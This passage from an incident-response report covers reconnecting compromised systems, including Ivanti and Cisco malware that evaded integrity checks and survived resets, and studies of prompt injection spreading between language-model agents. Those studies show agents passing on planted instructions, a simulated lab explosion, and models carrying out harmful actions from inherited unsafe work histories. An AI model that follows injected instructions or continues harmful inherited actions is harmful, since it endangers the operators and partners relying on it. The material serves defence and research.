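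Lin and colleagues describe how one web shell, BUSHWALK, avoided the checker. The attackers kept an encrypted copy in a folder that the checker skipped. When they sent a web request containing a particular misspelling of a browser component's name, the gateway decrypted the web shell, replaced a legitimate file with it and added that file to the checker's list of exceptions. A request with a slightly different misspelling reversed these changes. If the attackers finished between two scans, the checker would find the legitimate file in place.

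More fundamentally, an intruder with full control of a gateway could interfere with the tool meant to inspect it. CISA advises organisations to choose devices they can restore from trusted media, which gives them a root of trust (a starting point that the intruder could not have altered). CISA says that if software on a device can change the device's own checking tool, the only other way to get a root of trust is to return the device to the manufacturer.

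Ivanti defended the checker as one layer of security but conceded much of this. It said the tool took a snapshot and could not necessarily detect an intruder who had returned the gateway to a clean state, and told customers to use continuous monitoring as well. On 27 February it released an improved external version, which CISA also recommended. A scan that finds a web shell is good evidence of compromise, but a clean scan is much weaker evidence that a gateway is sound.

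### Whether an intruder could survive a factory reset

CISA's advisory also cast doubt on the main step in the agency's order. Its researchers installed a free virtual version of Connect Secure on a closed network and attacked it through the known flaws. They gained full control, kept it through factory resets and upgrades, and got past the integrity checker. Their method worked from an encrypted part of the disk, so an administrator could find it only by decrypting that part and comparing it with a clean installation, which CISA considered impractical at the time.

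Ivanti replied that nobody had seen this method in a real attack. The company believed that an attacker who tried the method remotely would lose the connection to the gateway. It also believed that customers were not at risk if they had installed the patches and successfully reset a physical gateway or deployed a new virtual one.

That last distinction narrows the disagreement, because CISA had tested a virtual gateway and Ivanti acknowledged that factory resets of virtual gateways "have not been consistently successful". In late February, Ivanti began advising customers who had not yet completed a reset to install a new virtual gateway instead. A new virtual gateway does not depend on anything stored on the compromised one, including the recovery copy that a factory reset uses.

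Attackers were trying to exploit that dependence. Lin and colleagues analysed a program, LITTLELAMB.WOOLTEA, written to alter the recovery copy so that a factory reset would reinstall the malware. The attempt failed because the recovery copy and the running software had different encryption keys, which the malware's developers had not allowed for. Mandiant and Ivanti examined an affected gateway after a reset and found no trace of the malware.

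This is good evidence that the reset worked on that gateway, but weaker evidence that resets would keep working. The keys differed because someone had updated the gateway since installation. They would have matched on a gateway with no updates, and attackers might have corrected their mistake later. CISA's laboratory result shows that surviving a reset was possible in at least one setup, but not how often a real intruder could have done so.

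CISA kept the reset as a condition for reconnection. The second supplemental direction, as updated on 4 March, warns that a skilled attacker might survive a reset and stay dormant for any length of time, and that continuing to use the gateways carries significant risk. It leaves each agency to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Even an imperfect rebuild can be much better than an imperfect scan. Suppose a gateway has a 20% chance of being compromised, and a scan detects half of all compromises with no false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of compromise is still about 11%. If a rebuild removes 95% of compromises, rebuilding the gateway instead lowers the chance from 20% to 1%, even if no one can detect the compromise.

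Scanning the rebuilt gateway might add little, because malware sophisticated enough to survive the rebuild can probably deceive the checker too, as CISA's malware did. A clean scan would halve the remaining 1% chance that malware survived if the scan and the rebuild failed independently, but they probably don't, so the chance stays close to 1%. Watching the gateway's connections from another machine would be more useful.

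### Capturing evidence before changing a device

CISA handled a later attack on Cisco firewalls differently. On 25 September 2025 it issued emergency directive *ED 25-03* about attackers who had altered permanent memory in some firewalls so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. Agencies had until the end of the next day to copy the working memory of public-facing ASA hardware, one of Cisco's firewall lines, and send it to CISA. If CISA found a compromise, the agency using the firewall had to disconnect it immediately but leave it switched on.

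Switching off a firewall erases its working memory, just as shutting down an agent can, and a reset can erase other traces from the disk. But if the device stays connected while investigators collect evidence, the intruder can still use it.

Attackers may also destroy evidence when they notice a response. CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* told agencies to follow its steps in exact order because any deviation could trigger the attackers' countermeasures. Pressing the tab key to complete a command could crash the firewall. CISA also told agencies not to block the attackers' internet addresses without consulting it, because the attackers were watching for changes and could quickly move elsewhere.

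Even the approved method disturbed the firewall. Staff first ran commands to look for the malware in memory and saved the results on another machine, because a restart might erase the evidence. They then restarted the firewall and forced it to write a copy of its memory to disk, which could interrupt the network.

The Ivanti order put containment first. Its steps for returning a gateway to service did not include copying the disk or memory before the reset, although CISA's general playbooks call for collecting evidence before eradication. Waiting would have been harder to justify than in the Cisco case because agencies could not rely on the integrity checker to identify which gateways were safe to leave connected. A day's delay was useful in the Cisco case because CISA had a memory test that could identify known malware.

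That test could not check for malware that nobody knew about. In April 2026, CISA (2026) announced the discovery of FIRESTARTER, malware on Cisco firewalls that could survive restarts and patches. According to Cisco (2026), attackers had broken in before customers installed the September 2025 fixes, and the malware stayed in the operating system underneath the firewall software. The attackers could therefore keep their access even after the fixes closed the original way in.

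CyberScoop reports that CISA found FIRESTARTER on a federal agency's firewall after network monitoring picked up suspicious connections. As with Volexity's discovery of the Ivanti attacks, the evidence came from the device's traffic rather than its own status reports.

Cisco published a command that searches for the malware's running process by name, but warned that attackers could change the name. A legitimate process with the same name could also get stuck and cause a false alarm. To remove the malware fully, Cisco recommended erasing the firewall and reinstalling its software. After a confirmed compromise, it advised customers to treat every setting as untrusted, reconfigure the firewall, and create new keys and certificates. This advice goes further than the Ivanti order, which let agencies reimport their old settings.

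As a temporary measure, customers could pull out the power cord, because an ordinary restart command would not remove the malware. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, told providers to check affected firewalls for signs of compromise, install updates, and then unplug the firewalls by 29 April. Federal agencies had until 30 April, according to SecurityWeek (2026). In September the instruction had been to leave a compromised firewall's power on. Both instructions make sense in sequence, because the memory has to be copied before the power goes off.

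The Cisco case also showed that agencies' own reports can be wrong. A forum post by TripleHelix (2025), *ED 25-03 Guidance for Device Updates and Patching November 12, 2025*, reproduces guidance in which CISA reported that some devices marked "patched" were running software that was still vulnerable. The agencies may have reported honestly but installed the wrong version. Reports giving the exact version number would have been easier to check than reports saying "patched".

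A 2026 directive on Cisco's SD-WAN products, which manage networks spread over many sites, also required evidence collection. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* (2026) reports that agencies had to store logs outside the devices, collect forensic evidence and install updates, and then rebuild if they found an intruder had gained full control. The evidence included snapshots of virtual machines, according to ExecutiveGov.

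Virtual machines make it easier to isolate a system while preserving evidence. The computer that hosts a virtual machine can cut its network connection and copy its memory without running any commands inside it. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide for manufacturers, includes instructions for removing a virtual machine from the network and taking a snapshot of it. An AI agent that runs in a virtual machine could be handled the same way, so responders could stop it quickly and still keep a record of what it was doing.

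### What a rebuild requires for an agent

The principle behind the Ivanti order was to rebuild from a known-good state and replace every secret, without trying to prove the old system clean. The hypothetical company could reinstall its purchasing agent's software fairly easily. The agent's memory would be harder to rebuild, because the company wants to keep some of what the agent has learned.

Restoring the agent's notes after a rebuild can bring the compromise back, just as reimporting a gateway's old settings can. Lin and colleagues studied malware designed to survive upgrades in a similar way, by adding itself to a backup that the gateway automatically restored after each upgrade.

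An older copy of the notes is safe only if it predates the compromise, which may have begun well before anyone discovered it. Attackers were using the Ivanti flaws about five weeks before anyone announced them, so a backup from 1 January 2024 could already have contained malware. Suppose the purchasing agent made its first strange request on 1 June, but investigators trace the problem to a supplier's quote that arrived on 3 April. A copy from 30 March may be sound, but without preserved logs the company might have chosen a compromised copy from 30 May. Evidence is therefore useful even to an operator who intends to replace everything, because it helps identify good copies.

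If the company cannot tell when the compromise happened, it can follow Matsuoka's advice and rebuild the notes from records of known origin. Delivery times, for example, could come from the warehouse system. The company should import them as dates and numbers instead of letting the agent reread the suppliers' messages, because one of them may contain the hidden instruction. It should also keep a sealed copy of the old notes for investigators, where no working agent can read it.

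The company should keep its trusted copies and their digital fingerprints where the agent cannot change them. Asking the agent whether its memory is clean would have the same weakness as the integrity checker, because the evidence for clearing the suspect system would come from that system.

The company has to list every credential the agent could have read, which may include more than the keys it was given. The list might include a password in the shared folder, a token that another agent sent in a message, and the login of an employee who used the agent that morning. The company also has to replace any key that can create other credentials, as the signing key left behind at OpenAI showed.

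The company can revoke the old credentials as soon as it isolates the agent. It should issue new ones only after the rebuild, because a compromised agent could leak those too. It should also finish replacing the linked credentials before it reconnects the agent. Otherwise it would repeat the gap in the Ivanti timetable, with a clean purchasing agent taking orders from an attacker who still has an employee's password.

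Reinstalling the same model brings back any fault in its weights. Comparing the model file's fingerprint with the provider's would reveal whether someone had altered the file since its release, but would not detect a backdoor already present at release.

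## Reconnecting a supplier after ransomware: ION and Change Healthcare

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals steal data or make it unusable and demand payment, hit ION in January 2023 and Change Healthcare in February 2024. Each attack left many customers at once deciding when to reconnect. A customer can cut its own connection but can't search the supplier's servers, whereas the agencies in the Ivanti case controlled their gateways and could rebuild them. The customer has to rely on evidence from the supplier, which wants its customers back.

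### ION and its clients

ION Group supplies software for processing derivatives trades. Hackers seized control of its servers, and ION shut down access to some services on 31 January 2023, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. The outage affected 42 clients. It also hit about a fifth of CME Group's 67 clearing members, the firms that settle trades through its clearing house. Some clients had to process trades by hand and file regulatory reports late. More than a month later, the US derivatives regulator was still catching up on a key weekly report, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which attributes the attack to a Russian gang called LockBit.

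Because ION had shut off access itself, its clients mainly had to decide when to return. How long they could wait depended on how well they could manage without the software. A firm that can process trades by hand for a month can ask for more evidence before reconnecting than one that falls further behind every day. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, guidance for financial firms and authorities, also says that good contingency plans reduce the pressure to reconnect hastily. In the reconnection rule, a fallback lowers C, the cost of staying disconnected.

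The Futures Industry Association, a trade body, set up a task force after the attack and published its findings in September 2023. Reactions were mixed, and FOW (2024) quotes a complaint that the recommendations seemed "light on specifics".

### Change Healthcare and the hospitals

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance claims, payments and pharmacy transactions for much of the US health system. Its systems went offline on 21 February 2024 and stayed down for many months, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2025). The firm also reports that Change paid a $22 million ransom to have the stolen data deleted. At best, the payment bought a promise to delete the data, and it gave hospitals no evidence that Change's systems were safe.

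Hospitals had few alternatives to Change, which the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* (2025) describes as the main source of more than 100 critical functions. The attack left some of Change's systems unaffected, and hospitals had to decide whether to stay connected to those. On 24 February the American Hospital Association (2024) told them to weigh the risk of connecting against the business and clinical disruption of disconnecting.

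In a March survey by the American Hospital Association (2024), 94% of hospitals reported financial effects from the outage, and more than half called them "significant or serious". A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, to an association that was lobbying on their behalf, but the losses are plausible for organisations that could not submit claims.

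UnitedHealth says it restored 99% of Change's pharmacy network services on 7 March, after 15 days, and its electronic payments platform on 15 March, after 23 days. It began releasing claims software on 18 March, according to the Nebraska Hospital Association. Some customers did not return as soon as services became available. The Record reports that Xavier Becerra, then US health secretary, warned that rural hospitals, smaller institutions and providers serving vulnerable people were still struggling to reconnect.

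UnitedHealth also advanced more than $2 billion to health-care providers. The advances kept providers in business and made waiting less costly, so hospitals that received them were under less pressure to reconnect before seeing good evidence that it was safe.

### The evidence UnitedHealth offered

UnitedHealth Group published a list of the checks it had made before restoring two of Change's services, Relay Exchange and Assurance. It restored the systems from clean backups. Security tools from Trend Micro and Amazon scanned them, as did a team from Palo Alto Networks. Change also scanned for known vulnerabilities, and another firm, Bishop Fox, tried to break in through the parts exposed to the internet. Finally, Mandiant scanned the servers again and cleared them for use. Reconnecting customers could ask for documents from Bishop Fox, Mandiant and UnitedHealth.

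Several outside companies took part in Change Healthcare's recovery. UnitedHealth promised that no service would return until Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks or both had cleared it, and it promised round-the-clock monitoring afterwards. OpenAI reported much less than this before it restarted its tests in July 2026.

The checks had limits. Bishop Fox's test could show whether a new intruder would get in, but it could miss one who was already inside. Several scanners can catch what one misses, but they may all miss malware that nobody has seen before. The backups were clean only if UnitedHealth had the right start date for the intrusion, and it was relying on that date before Mandiant had finished investigating. Mandiant both led the investigation and cleared the servers, so a mistake in its account of the attack could also have affected the clearance.

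A supplier's assurance is useful only if a compromised supplier would be less likely to give it than a sound one. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder remains in a supplier's systems. The supplier has a 90% chance of signing a statement that its systems are sound if they are, and a 60% chance if an intruder remains, because it may honestly have missed the intruder. The signature lowers the probability of compromise only from 10% to 6.9%. If an outside firm's search would prevent three-quarters of the mistaken signatures, a signature would lower the probability to 1.8%.

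If 100 hospitals each decide to reconnect based on the same report, they are all relying on one check, and an error in the report would mislead all of them.

### Reconnection rules in finance

SIFMA, a US trade association for securities firms, first published guidance on reconnection in 2020. It updated the guidance in 2023 because of concern about outside suppliers, including small ones that perform critical functions. The current version, the *Financial Services Sector Reconnection Framework* (2025), has five phases, in which the compromised company assesses the attack, repairs its systems, gives its partners assurance, reconnects in stages and returns to full service. The assurance phase usually ends with an attestation, a signed statement of what the company has done and what it has not finished.

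The framework is voluntary, and each partner decides for itself whether to disconnect or reconnect. A partner's security staff may disconnect in an emergency, but business managers normally decide whether to reconnect, after security staff advise them on the remaining risk. This makes disconnecting easier than reconnecting, which suits the different thresholds for the two decisions.

Two clearing organisations have binding rules on reconnection. One is the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), which guarantees trades in US-listed options. Under a rule the SEC approved in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2023), a member that OCC has disconnected must sign five statements and answer 11 questions if OCC asks.

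The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) owns three agencies that clear and settle securities trades. Their rules have allowed them to disconnect a participant since October 2021, according to the *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2025) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The notice describes a proposal to add conditions for reconnection, which the SEC approved in November 2025. The DTCC conditions in the table come from PolicyRisk's summary, *SEC Greenlights Fixes for Wall Street System Glitches and Outages* (2025).

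| Evidence | OCC rule | DTCC rules | SIFMA and G7 Cyber Expert Group guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and cause | Account of the incident, affected OCC data and systems, and failed controls | Timeline and root cause | Timeline, method of entry and effects on partners |
| Outside report | Not among the 11 questions | Report by an outside security firm, or a summary of it | Recommended, but not always required |
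| Proof of repair | Steps taken, changes made and checks on data | Serious faults resolved; at least 72 hours of normal operation | Restoration to a trusted state, with test results |
| New credentials | Whether OCC logins were at risk and, if so, whether the member replaced them | None in the summary | No separate item |
| Trial connection | Not among the 11 questions | Message tests in a test environment | Test transactions with selected partners, then a gradual return under closer monitoring |
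| Signatory | A senior executive | A company officer; the company must also provide an indemnity | A person accountable for security or operations; SIFMA also allows an outside firm |

Partners often have to decide whether to reconnect before anyone knows exactly what happened. SIFMA says that the full forensic report usually arrives after the assurance phase and that most firms don't consider it necessary for the decision. OCC lets a member reconnect before finishing its security changes if it promises to make them promptly. The member must also tell OCC immediately if it later discovers that the incident compromised more of OCC's data or systems. That notice lets OCC reconsider a clearance based on an incomplete investigation.

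Trial connections mainly test whether data arrives intact. SIFMA recommends low-value transactions, first in a test system and then in the live system outside business hours. A hidden intruder can leave these transactions alone and do nothing suspicious during DTCC's 72 hours of normal operation. The trials are still worth running because they can reveal corrupted records and limit losses if something goes wrong. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* also suggests preparing a rollback plan before attempting to reconnect, in case the reconnection fails.

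### Who bears the risk

A disconnected supplier loses business every day, so it has a reason to describe its repairs favourably. It may also have reasons to withhold details. An industry group told the SEC that OCC's form could give attackers a roadmap or expose the member to lawsuits. The SEC replied that OCC would keep the information confidential. A single clearing house can promise this more easily than a supplier that has to send the same details to hundreds of customers.

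DTCC's agencies had wanted to see the outside firm's full report, but after comments from SIFMA they agreed to accept a summary. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1* (2025) attributes the change to concern about disclosing material non-public information. A summary protects that information but makes it harder for the agencies to check how the firm reached its conclusions. The rules bar a participant from using an affiliate or one of its own connection providers as the outside firm, and the agencies can reject a firm they do not consider reputable.

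Partners can reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence. A clinic that will run out of money on Friday has more reason to reconnect than a bank with a working fallback. But a partner may leave harm to others out of its calculation. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 1% chance that a supplier is still compromised, and that reconnecting would cost it $50,000 if so. Its expected loss from reconnecting now is $500, which is less than the $1,000 in business it would lose by waiting a day for a conclusive test, so it reconnects. If the intruder could also pass through the partner and do $200,000 of damage to its customers, the total expected loss is $2,500, and waiting would be better for the partner and its customers as a group.

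An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, solves only part of this problem. A supplier has more reason to check its systems carefully if it must pay for wrongly declaring them safe. But if the indemnity covers only the direct partner, that partner has less to lose by reconnecting early, while its customers remain unprotected.

A clearing house is better placed to consider the wider harm, because a compromise that disrupts its systems can affect everyone who settles trades through it. DTCC's rules require at least two members of its agencies' most senior management committee to approve a reconnection. The agencies also hold participants responsible for the outside providers they connect through. A firm that connects through a supplier like ION therefore has a reason to agree with it, before any attack, on what evidence the supplier will provide.

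### Agents run by different companies

Suppose the hypothetical company's purchasing agent sends orders to sales agents run by 20 suppliers. When the company warns them about the agent's strange requests, the suppliers stop accepting its messages. SIFMA's framework lets a partner pause traffic in only one direction, so a supplier could refuse new orders but keep sending delivery notices. Before accepting orders again, the suppliers would want much the same evidence as ION's or Change's customers wanted.

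New credentials would be the easiest item to provide, and the suppliers would not have to rely on the company's assurance that the credentials had changed. Each supplier controls the keys to its own ordering system, so it can revoke the old key and issue a new one once the company has rebuilt the agent.

The company could also show what the agent had sent to each supplier, if it had kept logs that the agent could not alter. The suppliers could compare those logs with their own records. A message that appeared only in a supplier's records would suggest that the company's logs were incomplete or that someone else had used its key.

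Sharing details of the attack would need more care than with ordinary malware. SIFMA encourages compromised companies to share indicators of compromise, such as signs of unusual network traffic, so that partners can search for the same intruder. For a prompt injection, the most useful indicator might be the malicious text itself, but a supplier's agent that reads the incident report could follow it. The company should send the text to a named person, in a form that agents will not open automatically. A digital fingerprint of the text would be safer to share, but it would match only exact copies, and an agent may have reworded the instruction before passing it on.

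The company would find it harder to prove that it had rebuilt the agent. It could supply fingerprints of the agent's software, instructions, tools and restored memory, but suppliers would need an outside firm with access to the company's servers to confirm that the running agent matched them. If the company rents its model, neither it nor the outside firm can normally inspect the weights, so the model's provider would have to confirm which version is running. That confirmation would not show how the model will behave. If a supplier's own agent uses the same model, it has any fault in the weights, whether or not it reconnects to the purchasing agent.

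The company could begin the trial with one supplier, preferably one whose agent has few connections to other companies. SIFMA suggests deciding in advance which critical partners to reconnect first. That makes sense for restoring important services, but the first partner to reconnect also takes the most risk. Small orders would limit the losses, though they might never trigger an instruction that applies only to invoices above $10,000. The company could therefore send large orders to a test version of the supplier's system, where no money moves, and keep live orders small until the trial ends.

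The company could name someone to sign the attestation. If the strange requests came from the model's training, that person could confirm that the agent had new keys and a lower spending limit, but could not honestly confirm that the model would never make such requests again. Both SIFMA and the G7 group ask companies to state explicitly what they have not finished. The G7 annex also allows a company to attest that it is ready for a reduced but safe level of service. The company could therefore attest that the purchasing agent can only draft orders and that a person approves each one before it goes out. An outside firm could check this without knowing why the model misbehaved.

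## Experiments on stopping spread between language-model agents

One agent can pass a harmful instruction to another, so a supplier has reason to refuse messages from a suspect purchasing agent. Researchers have tested several ways to stop this spread in simulated groups of agents. Their experiments help show how to isolate or repair an agent, but offer little evidence about when to reconnect one.

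### How an instruction spreads

Prompt injection can spread if an agent that follows a planted instruction also repeats it in messages that other agents read. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), two studies from 2024 demonstrated this. *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, used text that copied itself between agents. *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, placed a manipulated image in one agent's memory, and the image spread as simulated agents interacted in pairs.

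An instruction can also spread without being copied exactly. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. In one run, an attacker sent a malicious instruction to an agent called Faraday, which told another agent, Curie, to drop everything for an urgent customer order. Curie passed the request to the lab manager, Atlas, which told Deng, the agent in charge of the laboratory robot, to get the robot ready. Deng ran the code, and the simulated laboratory exploded. The agents reworded the request as they passed it on, so a filter searching for the attacker's exact text could have missed the later messages.

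*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that saved files could carry an instruction through several agents in three open-source frameworks, without any conventional software flaw. An instruction could therefore still spread if an operator blocks messages between agents but leaves shared files readable.

### The spread condition

An outbreak grows if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other before someone isolates it. Epidemiologists call that average R. For a large group of similar agents,

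R = contacts per hour × chance of adoption × hours before isolation.

A contact occurs when another agent reads something the infected agent wrote. Adoption means the reader acts on the instruction and starts passing it on. Suppose, for illustration, that an infected agent makes 6 contacts an hour and that each has a 0.4 chance of leading to adoption. If the operator isolates each infected agent after 30 minutes, R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, is 6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 and the outbreak grows. If isolation takes 20 minutes, R is 0.8 and the outbreak declines. R is exactly 1 when isolation takes 25 minutes.

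At R = 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one agent infects an average of five in total, including the first, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. At R = 1.2, the average total is about 32 after ten generations of transmission and still rising. Chance matters a great deal while few agents are infected, and if contacts occur at random, about 69% of outbreaks at R = 1.2 die out. A company could therefore come through several incidents unharmed even though its isolation procedure is too slow.

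The formula assumes that all agents are equally easy to infect, that every contact reaches a healthy agent, and that isolation stops all further spread. The second assumption fails in the hypothetical company, where the purchasing agent has only five colleagues and would soon contact the same ones again, so R overstates the spread in such a small group.

R can also understate the spread if an isolated agent leaves messages where others can read them. On a shared board like the one OpenAI's agents used, one post can reach hundreds of readers. They can keep reading it after the operator isolates its author, until the operator removes the post.

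Faster isolation is one of three ways to lower R. Limiting agents to 4 contacts an hour would also lower R from 1.2 to 0.8, and an operator can do that before anyone knows which agents are infected. Making agents harder to persuade would lower R to 0.75 if the chance of adoption fell from 0.4 to 0.25.

In the isolation rule, pL > C, spread makes L larger than the harm one agent could do alone, because isolating that agent early also protects the agents it would have infected.

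### Tencent's epidemic account

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab use a model of this kind to explain how a large group of agents could get out of control even though each agent rarely misbehaves by itself. One agent finds a harmful shortcut, others adopt it, and the group fails if adoption outpaces correction and isolation. An agent might be very unlikely to invent the shortcut but quite likely to follow it when given work that already uses it.

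To test that idea, the researchers built 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as handling refunds, medical data and software releases. Each task gave the agent tools for inspecting the situation, a harmful action and a safe alternative. A version of the Qwen-27B model with weakened refusals then wrote an unsafe work history for each task that stopped just before the harmful action would run. The researchers gave this history to another agent as if it were its own earlier work, with the single instruction "Continue". For comparison, they also gave each agent the normal task and, separately, a direct request to take the harmful action. The table shows how often agents carried out the harmful action.

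| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The GLM-5.3 result is the most worrying for an operator because the model usually resisted a direct request but completed more than half of the harmful actions it inherited. In seven of the 20 tasks, it resisted the direct request but continued the harmful action from the inherited history, and it never did the reverse. The history made no clear difference for Qwen because it obeyed nearly every direct request anyway.

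The researchers also cut some histories short. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history ended with a complete command, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. Leaving such a command in an agent's session may therefore be more dangerous than leaving a long discussion of the same plan. DeepSeek did no harm in any of the 60 cases, but it didn't recover either, because it always ran out of time or left the task unresolved instead of completing the safe alternative.

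The study also examined 14 agent-testing set-ups from public code, looking for hidden links between runs that were supposed to be separate. In the default configuration of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, two runs in separate containers shared a network. The researchers placed three freshly generated markers in one container and read them from the other. The transfer failed when they switched off the second container's network access. Harbor, a testing system, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of attempt failed there. An operator could use random markers to check an environment for such links before restarting agents in it, and should also check whether a later run can read what an earlier one left.

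Even taken together, the two parts of the study do not show an outbreak. In the container test, the researchers supplied the other container's address and used no model, so the test shows that a link existed but not that an agent would find it. All the unsafe histories came from one altered model, and nobody has tested how closely they resemble what agents actually pass to one another. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition. A model with no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate as high as 13.9%, so the 0–5% figures do not establish that misbehaviour is rare. The study did not measure contact rates or the time before isolation, which are both needed to calculate R.

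The experiment is still good evidence against letting a suspect agent resume its work. Pausing the purchasing agent halfway through changing a supplier's bank details and later telling it to continue would recreate the experiment's conditions. The company should instead start a new session and make the agent get fresh permission for anything begun in the old session. Wu and colleagues recommend the same check whenever one agent takes over another's work.

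### Warning instructions and "vaccines"

Peigné and colleagues tested four ways to make agents harder to infect. All four treat every agent the same way, so none needs a detector. Two added warnings to the agents' standing instructions. The passive version told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious request safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also alerted the other agents. None of the remembered requests were about explosions, and one asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address.

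The researchers ran 36 simulations of each defence on each of five OpenAI models. Without a defence, 23.3% of runs ended in an explosion. Passive vaccines reduced that to 16.7%, the two kinds of warning to 12–13%, and active vaccines to 10%.

The researchers also gave agents harmless but unusual instructions to test whether the defenses made them less cooperative. Undefended agents followed 87.1% of these instructions, and vaccinated agents followed about as many. Agents given passive warnings followed 52.3%, and those given active warnings followed 60.7%. One version of GPT-4o had no explosions after active warnings, but it followed only 16.7% of the harmless instructions, down from 91.7%.

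Vaccines look like the better choice, though the evidence for them is limited. The researchers tested whether agents would follow one odd instruction, but did not measure how much of a research project the laboratory completed. The active vaccine also did not help every model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions rose from 5 to 7 out of 36 runs, which could easily be chance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks were simple. Even under the best defence, one run in ten ended in an explosion, so an operator would also need a way to isolate agents.

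### Cutting links and deleting agents

Isolating particular agents requires a detector. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one on normal conversations only, so it needs no examples of attacks. The detector converts each agent's reply into a list of numbers representing the reply's meaning, and combines that with information about the agent's neighbours and the whole group. BlindGuard then cuts the links of agents that differ most from the rest. An older system, G-Safeguard, learns from labelled examples of attacks and mainly cuts a suspect's outgoing links.

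*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) goes further and deletes the most anomalous agent in each round of discussion. In the main tests, four agents discussed exam-style questions. When an attacker controlled one of the four and all ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GUARDIAN raised the share of correct answers from 42.2% to 57.3% on general knowledge and from 32.3% to 52.2% on mathematics. It detected more than 80% of anomalies on average. Between 8% and 31% of the agents it removed had been giving correct answers, depending on the subject and the type of fault.

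Those mistakes did little damage because all four agents were answering the same question, so a group that lost a sound agent still had others to do the work. Even with no attacker present, groups using GUARDIAN did slightly better on general knowledge than undefended ones (57.2% against 54.5%). But in the hypothetical company, deleting the purchasing agent by mistake would stop all purchasing, because no other agent does its job.

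### Replacing attackers and correcting infected agents

Cutting off the original attacker may come too late, because agents it has already infected can keep spreading its instructions. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a defence that dealt only with attackers to one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds, the share of agents giving harmful or wrong answers was higher under the attacker-only defence, by 11% for attacks on memory and 30% for attacks through tools.

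INFA-Guard treats attackers and the agents they infect differently. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least likely to be one. It leaves infected agents in place but has another model rewrite their replies to remove harmful or misleading content. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, INFA-Guard reduced the share of agents that succumbed to tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%. G-Safeguard, which cuts links between agents, reduced it to 13.1%. On mathematics questions, both systems reduced the share from 18.0% to 6.7%.

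Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o, which rewrote the replies. It was a stronger model than the agents it corrected, and its instructions were to give the correct answer. A group can therefore score better even if the infected agents have not changed. The paper gives no detection accuracy for INFA-Guard and no results without an attack, so it is hard to tell how often the system replaced a sound agent or what harm that did.

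Replacement by copying would also need changes before a company could use it. The copy takes on the healthy agent's role, memory and tools as well as its model, so a copy of the shipping agent would be no use for buying supplies. The company would have to prepare a clean purchasing agent in advance.

### Repairing the source and replaying later steps

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to trace an infection to its source and repair it there. It records each agent's messages, memory, tool results and replies at every round. A small trained model starts from the most suspicious points in that record and follows the links between agents to find the likely path of infection. Another model checks each point on the path and identifies the source. PropGuard then repairs the source, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory or rerunning a tool, and replays every later step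 that depended on it.

Yan and colleagues also tested the system with link-cutting in place of repair and replay. This is the fairest comparison of the two approaches because nothing else changed. Under prompt injection, groups answered 83.3% of common-sense questions correctly with repair and 76.7% with link-cutting. Under memory attacks, the figures were 93.3% and 85.0%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 questions, which would make the differences only four and five questions. Both differences favor repair, but a larger test could change their size considerably.

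Replay can fully repair the damage only if the agents' actions can be undone. A group of agents can easily answer a question again, but if the purchasing agent has already paid a fraudulent invoice, replaying its morning's work will produce a correct order without recovering the money. A company could make replay more useful by holding payments for an hour, so it can still cancel them if an investigation finds a bad source.

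The table lists the responses. The figures on harm and useful work for the last four come from Yan and colleagues, who tested all four systems against memory attacks on the same tasks. In those rows, harm means the share of agents that gave harmful or wrong answers.

| Response | Detection accuracy | Harm, without and with the response | Useful work, without and with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
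| Warning instructions | No detector | Explosions in 23% and 12–13% of runs | 87% and 52–61% of harmless requests followed |
| Active vaccines | No detector | Explosions in 23% and 10% of runs | 87% and 88% of harmless requests followed |
| Cutting links (G-Safeguard) | Not given in this comparison | 46% and 18% of agents | 53% and 80% of group answers correct |
| Deleting agents (GUARDIAN) | Over 80% on average in its own tests; 8–31% of removals mistaken | 46% and 18% of agents | 53% and 82% of group answers correct |
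| Replacing and correcting (INFA-Guard) | Not reported | 46% and 12% of agents | 53% and 87% of group answers correct |
| Repair and replay (PropGuard) | Shown in charts, without exact figures | 46% and 8% of agents | 53% and 93% of group answers correct |

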